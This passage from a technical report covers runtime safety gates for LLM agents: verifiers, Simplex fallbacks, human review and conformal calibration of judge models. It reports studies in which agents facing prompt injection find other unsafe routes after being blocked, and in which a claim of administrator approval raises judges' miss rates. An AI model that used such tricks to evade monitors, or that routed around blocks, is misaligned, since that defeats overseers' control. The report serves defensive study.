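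An airline can use this result by having a program calculate that $370 is left under today's cap and put that number in the prompt. The model should then propose a permitted amount more often, which avoids a rejection and another attempt. The gate still has to check the amount, because the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will stay under the cap.

Barbieri and colleagues also show that a decision's similarity to a good answer doesn't reliably indicate whether it follows the rules. They scripted an artificial adviser whose investments had an average agreement of 94% with a reference portfolio, but it broke a rule in 42% of its runs, usually by splitting orders badly.

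Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, apply the same idea to industrial plants, where a model can identify a fault correctly and still recommend something dangerous. The model receives alarms, sensor readings, procedures and a level of authority, and has to produce a structured record of what it proposes. The record must pass five hard gates:

- it is complete and well formed;
- its evidence is valid and up to date;
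- it recognises the relevant hazard;
- the action is within the model's authority and follows procedure;
- the predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

A record that fails any of these gets no score, because a weighted average could hide the failure. With the weights that the framework uses for passing records, an action that scored zero for authority and procedure but was perfect otherwise would get 0.80 out of 1. Similarly, the $420 refund breaks R2, and satisfying R1 and R3 does not make up for that.

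The framework has three levels of authority. At the first, a model may only advise. At the second, it may propose actions for a human to approve, and at the third, it may propose actions within fixed limits. The same recommendation can be acceptable at one level and forbidden at another. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as proper actions, and in one distillation-column case escalating is the required answer. Training or testing that rewards only completed tasks would therefore penalise a model for correctly handing over a decision. ADMITBench so far covers two plant profiles and includes no model results, so it offers a method of measurement but no failure rates.

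### When blocking helps and when it costs

Gates can increase, rather than reduce, the number of tasks an agent completes. Reddy and colleagues added four gates to their simulated airline, which checked whether a booking could be cancelled, whether baggage charges were right, whether a change affected the number of passengers, and whether the agent had read a record before editing it. Task success for gpt-4o-mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. Repeating the experiment with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%.

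GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates. The test was not repeated, and the margin of error around the gain nearly includes zero. The gates were also written for the same 50 tasks used to test them, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

All 161 blocks by the cancellation gate were correct, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks stopped something the agent should have done. A deterministic gate with a wrong rule makes the same mistake every time. Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly the whole gain to the cancellation gate. Their figures support this only weakly, because removing it from a set of five gates lowered success by 2 points. Removing any one of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points. With so few runs, some of these differences may be due to chance.

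Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE on the same kind of tasks with three newer models. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. GPT-5.2 gained most on the airline tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.5 points.

These gains depend on how the test counts success. A task passes only if the final database is correct, which includes complying with the company's policy, so a gate that prevents a violation can turn a failure into a success. Gates can't produce this gain if the tools already enforce the policy. When Reddy and colleagues added gates to such tools in a retail setting, the success rate went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference within the margin of error and partly due to a bug in a gate.

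Gates have greater drawbacks when they must check whether the agent's sources are trustworthy. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a collection of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material the agent reads. The agent used GPT-4o. In all the results below, the system also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
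|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the permitted tools | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, rules on each action and its data | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, strict information-flow rules | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The strict rules refuse any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted material. This blocks many honest tasks, such as paying an invoice that arrived by email. The finer rules check whether the user requested the action and where its details came from, which nearly doubles the number of completed tasks with about the same security. Task completion is still 21 points lower than with no added protection. The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even though FORGE blocked all their tool calls. Excluding those, the attack success rate is 0.2% for the finer rules and 0.3% for the strict ones. The remaining attacks worked through the agent's final written reply, which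 FORGE didn't check in this test.

Dantas and colleagues call the loss of useful work the "verifier tax". They cite a study of customer-service agents in which a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The result comes from one study, and Dantas and colleagues ask for independent replication. Measuring the tax would also require the rate of safe and correct completion for the same agents without a gate.

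DynaGuard is a clearer example. In the retail comparison, it doubled the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules, but the share the agent completed while following them fell from 25.5% to 9.6%. With Agent-C, that share rose to 53.3% on the same tasks and with the same model. The effect of blocking on task completion therefore varies, and seems to depend on how many blocks are mistaken and whether the agent can find a permitted way to finish.

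### What an agent does after a block

A blocked agent may repeat the same request, look for another action with the same effect, or tell the customer that a blocked refund is on its way. In one task from Reddy and colleagues, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed in all five runs.

Resubmitting a blocked decision only wastes time if the gate is deterministic and the facts stay the same. If the gate relies on a fallible judge, each new attempt is another chance for a wrong approval. A rule should limit the effect rather than one particular tool, so that a blocked action can't be carried out another way. R2 does this if its counter covers every way of paying. R4 applies to false promises in the chat, so the gate has to cover messages as well as payments.

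Explaining why a request was rejected can help the agent recover. In another test by Palumbo and colleagues, a group of agents needed approval before querying a database of drug labels. Without enforcement, they made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With FORGE, each blocked agent received an explanation, registered for approval and tried again. Unauthorised queries fell to zero, all 15 final answers were still correct, and the average run time rose from 59 to 67 seconds. Reddy and colleagues note that part of their own gain may come from such explanations rather than from the blocks.

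For the refund assistant, the reason could be "daily cap: $370 left". Limiting the model to perhaps two more attempts would keep it from searching indefinitely for gaps in the checks. After that, the pipeline should pass the case to a person or another system.

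## Handing the decision to a safer fallback

When a gate blocks a refund, the money stays where it is and the airline can sort out the case later. A car has no neutral option, because it keeps following its previous steering command if a gate blocks the new one. A chemical reactor keeps heating up while a program checks a change to its cooling valve. These systems need continuous control, so the pipeline needs a fallback ready before it rejects anything.

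### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers had a solution long before language models. *GURU* (2026) traces it to work by Lui Sha in 2001, under the name Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

- a high-performance controller, which is capable but unverified and normally has control;
- a safe controller, which is simple and may do no more than bring the system to a halt;
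- a safety monitor, which decides which of the two has control.

The monitor doesn't judge whether the capable controller's action is a good one. It tests whether the safe controller could still recover if it took over afterwards. If R is the set of states from which the safe controller is certain to recover, the switching condition is:

allow action u in state x ⇔ the state at the next check, predicted from x and u, is in R

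If the system starts in R and every prediction is correct, it is in R at every check, whatever the capable controller proposes. A company could therefore replace its model without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) reports that nobody had stated the exact conditions for this, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates them.

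### Switching too late and too early

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor checks every half second. The safe controller needs 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². From speed v, it stops within:

0.3v + v² / (2 × 5)

At 20 m/s, this is 6 + 40 = 46 metres. The car covers another 10 metres before the next check, so the monitor can let it keep its speed only while the obstacle is at least 56 metres away.

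| Distance now | Proposed action | Distance at next check | Needed to stop then | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Keep speed | 50 m | 46 m | Allow |
| 60 m | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 49.75 m | 50.4 m | Brake now |
| 50 m | Keep speed | 40 m | 46 m | Brake now |

In the last row, the car stops 4 metres short of the obstacle. If the monitor only tested whether the car could stop from its current position, it would allow another half second at full speed at 50 metres, because the car could still stop from there. At 40 metres the monitor would brake too late, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 28 km/h.

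A wrong assumption about the brakes has the same effect. On a wet road where the car brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 56 metres to stop. If the monitor still uses the dry-road figure and starts braking 50 metres from the obstacle, the car hits it at about 25 km/h despite the valid proof, which assumed dry-road braking.

To be safe, an engineer could assume that the brakes slow the car at only 2.5 m/s². At 72 km/h, the monitor would then have to switch to the fallback 96 metres before the obstacle. On a road where the car can see only 60 metres ahead, the capable controller could never drive at that speed, even in dry weather.

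The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back. If it uses the same threshold in both directions, small fluctuations can make the controllers alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering. The usual remedy, hysteresis, is to return control only once the system is well inside the recoverable region.

### What a robot adds to the equations

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested the switching condition on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They computed the recoverable region in advance from equations for the robot's motion, then reversed the capable controller's steering to trigger the monitor.

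In 4,000 simulated runs using the same equations, it was enough to predict one control step ahead, or 0.05 seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. A more realistic simulator, which included wheel slip and sensor noise, suggested predicting ten steps ahead. The physical robot needed more:

| Steps predicted ahead | Time | Largest deviation on the physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
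| 5 | 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 0.50 s | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

Jäger and colleagues proved that the safe controller recovers from the computed region, provided that the robot moves as the equations predict. The claim that 15 steps are enough on a real pavement rests only on 70 observed interventions without a violation, so the true failure rate could still be about 4%. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, make the general point that tuning a threshold on test data doesn't turn it into a formal guarantee.

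The monitor itself took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 at worst over about 82,000 decisions, well within the 50 milliseconds the robot has for each step.

Nesti and colleagues add two precautions that matter for any large model. They run the neural network in a separate virtual machine, so a fault or an attack there can't reach the monitor, the sensors or the motors. Their monitor can also switch to the fallback when the network's output arrives late, because a correct command that misses its deadline is no use to a moving vehicle.

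### Several fallbacks in order

Stopping is a crude response to every problem. An arbitration graph arranges many behaviours, such as following a lane or parking, in a hierarchy and picks among them. Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, added a verifier to this selection:

1. Find the behaviours that apply in the current situation and rank them.
2. Ask the highest-ranked behaviour for a command.
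3. Execute the command if it passes the verifier. Otherwise, go to the next behaviour.

The simulated car has three extra layers at the bottom of the ranking: continuing its last manoeuvre, following an escape route it planned earlier, and making an emergency stop. The verifier accepts a manoeuvre only if it comes with an escape route that avoids every position other vehicles could reach under worst-case assumptions.

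In one test, Spieker and colleagues deliberately made the lane-change behaviour too optimistic. Without the verifier, the car began to change lanes after 1.9 seconds and collided with a faster vehicle at 5.3 seconds. With the verifier, the car stayed in its lane until the other vehicle had passed. This single constructed scenario demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it works.

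The emergency stop skips the verifier because the car must do something even when every option fails verification. Stopping is therefore not guaranteed to be safe, and on a motorway it may not be. The Simplex condition avoids this problem by switching to the fallback while it is still certain to work.

A fallback should also fail for different reasons from the component it replaces. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where identical copies of a program share the same faults and the established defence is to use a different design. Asking the same language model again is therefore a weak fallback, though it can help if the first error was random.

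### Six ways to rely less on a model

Handing over control completely is only one option. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) lists six ways a system can reduce its reliance on a language model and what each requires. The refund examples are new to this report.

| Way | Refund assistant | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | A fixed formula sets the amount | Another source for the decision |
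| Influence | The model's fraud estimate counts for less | Other evidence to combine with it |
| Invocation | The model handles only unusual requests | A way to continue without it |
| Oversight | An employee reviews refunds above $200 | A way to check the output |
| Persistence | The airline cancels an approved voucher if the booking changes | A way to withdraw the decision |
| Latitude | The model can propose at most $100 | A limit enforced outside the model |

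Samani and Atkeson describe a robot search system that combined a model's knowledge of where people keep household objects with standard probability calculations. This cut planning and execution time by 63% in simulation. But when the model updated the probabilities directly, the robot failed in three of five trials.

They recommend adjusting reliance on the model as evidence about it accumulates. But a system that stops checking a reliable model will not detect if the model gets worse, so it should keep checking a random sample. For errors that matter even when rare, they recommend an independently verified mechanism.

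### A slow planner under a fast supervisor

A large model may need several seconds to answer, while a car needs a decision every second or faster. Qiu and Schotten (2026), in *Steins; Gate Drive*, deal with this by varying persistence. The model chooses one of several predicted futures early, and the car reuses that choice for a few seconds. The stored plan contains:

- an action and the time for which it stays valid;
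- conditions that must remain true, such as a gap of at least 12 metres to the car in front;
- conditions that cancel the plan, such as less than 2 seconds to a collision;
- a fallback action.

At every step, a program checks the clock, these conditions, and how far traffic has drifted from the forecast. If any check fails, the car takes the fallback action and requests a new plan. If they all pass, a second, shorter model call normally turns the plan into the next action, so the fast layer isn't purely deterministic.

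Qiu and Schotten calculate the remaining delay as:

lag = time to choose a plan + time to apply it − time for which the plan is reused

With GPT-5.4 mini, the average lag was 3.07 seconds when the car reused each plan for one second and −0.01 seconds when it reused each plan for four. The difference is mostly due to the longer reuse time, because the two model calls together took about four seconds in every setting. Since the lag is an average, some answers may still arrive late with four-second plans. Longer plans also made the car more cautious, and its mean speed fell from 73 km/h with one-second plans to 69 km/h with four-second plans and 50 km/h with twelve-second plans.

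No simulated car crashed at any of these settings, but each setting had only ten runs of 20 steps, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 28%. Models that drove directly, without stored plans, didn't crash either, so Qiu and Schotten don't claim that their system is safer. They do credit the validity and cancellation conditions with keeping the car safe, because switching off the drift check changed nothing. That is weak evidence, because they never switched off the conditions themselves.

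The car is designed to drop a stored plan as soon as a check finds that a condition has failed. Nobody has proved that the fallback action can prevent a crash. In the braking example, a gap of 12 metres would be far too short to stop for a stationary obstacle. To get a Simplex guarantee, the designers would have to derive the conditions from what the fallback can do.

Traffic lights allow more time. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (Shi, 2026) describes a controller that chooses a signal using predictions of the next minute's queues from an LSTM, a small neural network for sequences. The system consults a language model only if queues or waiting times grow quickly or the two best signals score almost equally. The language model can accept or adjust the controller's choice. If its output fails schema validation, the system uses the controller's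 original choice.

This arrangement is convenient because the fallback exists before the model starts writing. Schema validation catches only malformed advice, so a separate filter enforces the timing rules, such as a green light of 10 to 45 seconds. The filter can guarantee compliance with the rules it encodes, but the quality of the fallback depends on the predictor. Shi's paper labels its performance figures as illustrative placeholders for real simulation results, so they are not evidence that the design reduces congestion.

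### When two diagnoses disagree

Sometimes neither decision-maker is verified. Wu (2025), in *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture*, combines a simple statistical classifier with a language model that also reads charts of a machine's vibrations. If d_c and d_m are the diagnoses of the classifier and the model, and c_c and c_m their confidences, the rule is:

```
if d_c = d_m  and  max(c_c, c_m) >= θ:                 accept the shared diagnosis
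if d_c ≠ d_m  and  c_m - c_c >= Δ  and  c_m >= θ:      accept the model's diagnosis
otherwise:                                             abstain
```

Abstaining sends the case to a person or triggers further data collection. In one of Wu's cases, the classifier diagnosed a gear fault with 46.6% confidence and the model diagnosed looseness with 85%. With illustrative thresholds of θ = 0.7 and Δ = 0.2, the system would accept the model's diagnosis, which was correct, because its lead of 0.85 − 0.466 = 0.384 exceeds Δ. If Δ were 0.4, the system would abstain.

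The rule favors the model, because the system never uses the classifier's answer when the two disagree. It would abstain even if the classifier were 99% confident and the model 60%. But it can use the model's answer based on the model's own confidence, which is the share of its repeated answers that agree. A model that misreads a chart the same way every time would get 100%. Rescaling the confidences to match past accuracy helps on average, but it can't identify which confident answer is wrong. The model also receives the classifier's diagnosis before giving its own, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

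Wu reports that accuracy rose from 67.1% with the classifier alone to 95.7% with the classifier and the language model together. Relying on the language model clearly helped on that data, but the classifier was a weak baseline, since a neural network without a language model reached 79.3%.

The rule also ignores how serious each mistake is. In another of Wu's cases, the classifier called a misaligned machine normal and the model rightly overruled it. If the diagnoses were reversed, the same rule would let a confident model cancel a fault warning and leave a damaged machine running. A safer version would let the model raise an alarm by itself but require a person or a further measurement to cancel one. Wu suggests human review of confident conflicts for the most safety-critical uses. Thresholds for the remaining cases should be based on how often each side was right in past disagreements.

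### A person as the fallback

Most pipelines hand difficult cases to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common sorting rule. The system blocks forbidden actions, approves low-risk ones automatically, and sends the rest to a person. Risk depends on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

Samani and Atkeson would hand a decision to a fallback when the expected improvement outweighs the cost and delay. Suppose a refund model is right 90% of the time, an employee is right 97% of the time, and a review costs $6, including the customer's wait. If a wrong decision costs $300, a review saves an average of 0.07 × $300 = $21, which is more than it costs. If a wrong decision costs $50, a review saves an average of only $3.50, which is less than it costs.

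A person can be the fallback only if the decision can wait. In the braking example, the car at 60 metres has only half a second until the next check, when the monitor must act. The car has to brake first and ask for help afterwards. For slower decisions, each referral needs a deadline and a default action in case nobody answers.

The calculation also assumes that the employee reads carefully, and recent evidence on that is discouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions as it worked approved 40% (96 of 238) of those that went beyond its task. Participants who had written their own permission rules beforehand approved 67%, but they saw only the actions that their rules referred to them, so the rules may not have caused the difference.

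Expertise only partly protects people from accepting wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases. Rarer errors may be harder to catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court filing with invented cases that neither the lawyer nor the trial judge caught.

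Referring more cases to human reviewers can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that reviewers tire, so safety is highest when the system refers only some actions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 daily refunds are wrong. If the gate refers the 50 most suspicious, including 15 of the wrong ones, and a fresh reviewer catches 90% of those 15, the airline stops 13 or 14 wrong refunds. If it refers all 1,000 and a tired reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, it stops 10. These numbers are invented, but weak review is a real problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval.

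Better information can improve reviews. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that points reviewers to the evidence for each legal requirement when a defendant hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by more than a quarter. Reviewers also need to know an action's effect, including what it adds to earlier actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes approval screens that show this. For example, the screen for a fifth $100 refund would show the previous four. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends rotating reviewers, having them practise without AI, and flagging careless approvals.

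In the test case, the customer can get most of the money without waiting for the employee. If the airline owes a full refund for the cancelled flight, $290 is due whatever the earlier $130 was for. The pipeline can pay that amount immediately and leave the employee to decide only about the other $130.

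## Setting error limits when the checker can be wrong

The $290 refund goes out with a message to the customer. If the model isn't limited to approved messages, the airline needs a judge to check the message against R4, the rule against promises beyond policy. A judge sometimes misreads a message, so the airline can only limit how often that happens.

Suppose the assistant proposes 10,000 messages and 100 of them break R4. The judge misses 5% of the violations and blocks 2% of the acceptable messages.

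| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 violations | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 acceptable messages | 198 | 9,702 |

Of the 293 blocks, 198 (68%) are wrong, even though the judge passes 98% of acceptable messages. Violations are so rare that the 2% of acceptable messages it blocks outnumber them. An employee who reviews the blocked messages will mostly see acceptable ones, and may stop reading carefully.

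### The trade-off curve

Many judges give a score, and the gate blocks every message that scores at or above a threshold. Suppose the airline's judge has only three scores:

| Score | Share of violations | Share of acceptable messages |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.5% |
| Medium | 15% | 1.5% |
| Low | 5% | 98% |

If the gate blocks only high scores, it misses 20% of violations and falsely blocks 0.5% of acceptable messages. If it also blocks medium scores, it misses 5% and falsely blocks 2%, the rates used above. To miss nothing, it would have to block low scores as well, which means blocking everything. Blocking all high scores and a random two thirds of medium ones gives rates in between the first two settings, with 10% missed and 1.5% falsely blocked. The best achievable pairs of rates form the trade-off curve, or ROC curve.

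Theorem 2 of Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* states that a gate cannot improve on this curve without new information. Among all rules that use only what the gate knows before the action takes effect and miss at most a share β of violations, the lowest possible false-block rate is the curve's value at β.

The reason is a classical result by Neyman and Pearson. Catching one percentage point of violations adds 0.006 points of false blocks among high scores (0.5/80), 0.1 among medium scores and 19.6 among low ones. The best rule blocks high scores first, then medium, then low, and any other rule produces more false blocks for the same number of violations caught. A wrapper that rescales the scores or adds more thresholds therefore can't improve on the curve.

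The theorem doesn't rule out a better judge, since a stronger model may extract more from the same message, and extra facts may help too. Ray showed judges 123 pairs of tool calls with identical wording. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from untrusted tool output. A judge that reads only the call can do no better than chance. Telling judges where the instruction came from helped some models much more than others. A model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in 97% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 56% for a model with 3 billion and 50% for one with 0.5 billion.

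### Choosing the threshold from examples

The airline doesn't know its judge's true miss rate, so it has to set the threshold from examples. Conformal calibration does this without assuming anything about the shape of the scores:

1. Collect *n* messages known to break R4 that played no part in building the judge.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose δ, the tolerated chance of letting a violation through, and H, the number of judged steps per task. Calculate k = (n + 1) × δ / H, rounded down.
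4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold. If k is 0, block everything.

With 39 violations, a 10% limit and one message per task, k is (39 + 1) × 0.1 = 4. If the four lowest scores are 0.12, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.45, the gate blocks every message that scores 0.45 or more.

This works because, if the next violation comes from the same source as the 39 known ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places when all the scores are ranked. The gate misses it only if its score is among the lowest four, which has a probability of 4/40, or 10%.

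*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to other losses, such as the amount of money wrongly paid out. The loss must have a maximum B and must never rise as the gate gets stricter. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, give the condition that the threshold must satisfy:

n/(n + 1) × average loss on the examples + B/(n + 1) ≤ δ

In the airline's example, the threshold misses three of the 39 known violations, so the left side is 3/40 + 1/40 = 10%. The added 1/40 covers the uncertainty about the next case.

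Overman and Bayati use the condition to decide when a model should hand a choice to a more cautious model or a person. They measure the loss by the cautious party's own scores, so their guarantee doesn't cover that party's mistakes.

### An average promise

The method assumes that the known violations and the future ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new fare policy or a new version of the assistant can break this assumption, because either may lead to kinds of false promises that aren't in the sample.

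Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over both the new case and the random choice of calibration examples (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). The airline has only one set of examples, which may produce a threshold that misses more often than the average. With 39 examples and k = 4, there is a 44% chance that the threshold's true miss rate is above 10%, and a 14% chance that it is above 15%.

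*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a stronger guarantee, under which the error rate stays within the limit for all but a small share of possible calibration sets. It requires a stricter threshold or more data. To be 95% sure that the miss rate is at most 10%, the airline would have to lower its threshold from 0.45 to 0.12, the lowest score among its 39 violations.

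*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) limits a different rate, the share of approved outputs that are wrong. Its standard formula requires 738 approved examples to give 95% confidence that this rate is at most 5%, even if none of the examples is wrong. An exact calculation for yes-or-no errors would require only 59.

### When the only safe setting is to block everything

With 39 known violations and a 2% limit, 40 × 0.02 = 0.8, which rounds down to k = 0. The gate can then meet the limit only by blocking every message. Any other setting requires at least 49 known violations for a 2% limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit.

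Ray ran into this problem when testing 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of which were attackers' goals. At a 5% limit, all 23 gates blocked everything, because calibration needs at least 19 attackers' goals and only half of the 35 were available each time. At a 10% limit, Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the acceptable instructions. No judge was clearly better than this fairly small model, although the test was too small to show that they were equally good. The judges also saw the instructions without context, and some attackers' goals look harmless on their own.

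On a curated set of 60 tool calls, a judge with 7 billion parameters did much better at the same 10% limit. It missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of acceptable calls.

Calibration can't compensate for a weak checker. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a model's solutions to mathematics problems and allowed false alarms on 30% of the correct ones. The monitors caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions when they used scores from a separate model trained to check each step, but about half when they used the first model's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain.

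### Judges that answer only yes or no

Some judges give a verdict without a score, so there is no threshold to adjust. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) adjust the judge's prompt instead. They generate several versions and test each on violations held back for this purpose. They use the number of misses to calculate an upper limit on each version's true miss rate. Among the versions whose limit is low enough, they choose the one that lets the most acceptable requests through. If none qualifies, the method returns no prompt.

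Testing more prompts requires more data, because one of them may do well by luck. To be 95% sure that a single prompt misses at most 5% of violations, the team must test it on 59 violations and find no misses. With ten candidate prompts, a prompt must catch all of 104 violations. On four datasets of attacks and leaks, the chosen prompts stayed within their limits on new test cases from the same source as the calibration data.

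Automatic prompt improvement can also go badly wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its software ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with placeholder text. The program running the judge could no longer read its answers, so it recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 each time. Because 3 was close to the usual reference score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt. In another case, a wrong label led the system to delete correct compliance rules.

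### How blocking changes the next proposal

When the gate blocks a message, the assistant will usually write another. The calculations so far leave out this effect of the gate on proposals. If the judge misses 5% of violations independently each time, a false promise has a 14% chance of getting through in three attempts.

Logs recorded without a gate can't show how an assistant reacts to a block. Ray proves this with two assistants that have identical logs and equally accurate judges. After a block, one stops, while the other may propose a new violation and so needs more blocking to be equally safe. No analysis of the logs can distinguish the two assistants, because the logs contain no blocks.

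A gate can also use information from the proposals it has already blocked. In a two-step model with invented probabilities and a 5% limit on unsafe episodes, Ray's best gate with a full memory wrongly blocked an average of 0.55 proposals per episode, compared with 1.14 for the best gate with one fixed threshold.

To measure the effect in practice, Ray ran a small agent on 949 AgentDojo tasks with and without a gate:

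| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The drop from 45 to 30 could be due to chance. The drop to 4 is clearly real, but the gate achieved it by blocking most of the agent's calls.

In a second run of 389 of these tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, 29 succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking steers the agent onto new paths. But some of them may be ordinary variation, since the same 389 tasks with no gate produced 45 successful attacks in the first run and 38 in the second. Running the ungated agent twice and comparing the results task by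 task would show how much of the difference the gate causes.

### Messages written to fool the judge

An attacker looks for violations unlike those in the calibration set. For R4, a customer could ask the assistant to begin its reply with "Approved by the legal department", hoping to mislead the judge.

Ray tested a similar trick on 11 judges by adding a 16-token claim of administrator approval to 35 violations. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight judges. Gemma 2 9B's miss rate, for example, rose from 23% to 80%. For the other three, including two Claude models, the change was within the margin of error.

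If rewording can raise the miss rate by at most η at each step, Ray's limit on unsafe tasks rises from δ to δ + H × η. An airline that knew η could calibrate to a stricter target to compensate. But testing a few rewordings gives only a lower bound on η, and Ray lists finding a verified upper bound as an open problem. For Gemma, this one sentence already raises the miss rate by 57 points, which is too much for any sensible target to offset.

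*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) reports mixed results for thresholds that stay fixed while conditions change. With a 2% limit and a separate threshold for each field of a tool call, the method stayed within the limit in all 24 tests on unfamiliar sets of tools. But when attackers reworded their instructions, a fixed threshold let violations through 4.8% of the time on average and up to 60% in the worst case. Recalibration reduced the rate to at most 0.06%, but it requires labelled examples of the new attack, and some attacks may have succeeded by the time those are collected.

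### Adding up errors over many steps

If a judge misses 0.1% of violations, the chance that it misses at least one in a task with 20 judged steps is at most 20 × 0.1% = 2%. This holds even if the errors are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. If all 20 steps were violations and the errors were independent, the chance would be 1.98%. In normal use it would be far lower, because most steps aren't violations.

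False blocks add up in the same way. With a 2% chance of a false block per step, a task with 20 acceptable steps has about a 33% chance of at least one false block if the errors are independent, and at most a 40% chance otherwise.

Dividing the error limit among the steps means that calibration needs many known violations. A 2% limit over 20 steps allows 0.1% per step, which requires at least 999. Ray's alternative is to calibrate on complete tasks and count a task as failed if any violation gets through. This can work with as few as 49 tasks, but the recorded tasks must then resemble future ones as a whole.

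### When multiplying probabilities is legitimate

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a contract for each layer of a pipeline, which guarantees a property with a stated probability if the layer's assumptions hold. The user layer checks a plan against instructions and policy, the operational layer checks whether the system may act in its actual surroundings, and the functional layer controls the movement. They argue that these checks must stay separate because the information for each becomes available at a different time.

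For a care robot, they assume that the three layers keep their promises in 95%, 90% and 92% of cases. The chance that all three do so depends on how the failures are related:

| Calculation | Result | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08) | At least 77% | Only the three separate rates |
| 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 | 78.7% | Independent failures |
| 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 | 85.7% | Later rates measured where the earlier promises held |

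The last calculation is exact whether or not the failures are independent, because 0.94 and 0.96 are conditional probabilities, but both rates are invented. To measure them, an operator would have to know when the user layer's promise held, which the layer's approval doesn't establish. Runs of an agent also depend on one another, and a new model requires new measurements. Bensalem and colleagues therefore present their formulas as a target rather than as certificates ready for use.

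One of their formulas is also wrong. It adds back the cases in which two layers fail together, and they call the result a lower bound. But the formula counts as safe the cases in which all three layers fail, so the result is an upper bound. In their example it gives 83.0%, while the exact calculation from the same rates gives 82.6%.

When two judges check the *same* rule, shared failures instead raise the chance that both miss a violation. If each misses 5% of violations, both miss only 0.25% when their errors are independent, but 5% when they always fail on the same messages, in which case the second judge catches nothing extra. Ray found signs of such overlap in two large judges. For 41% of 34 selected violations, a single rewording got past both.

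### What a judge costs

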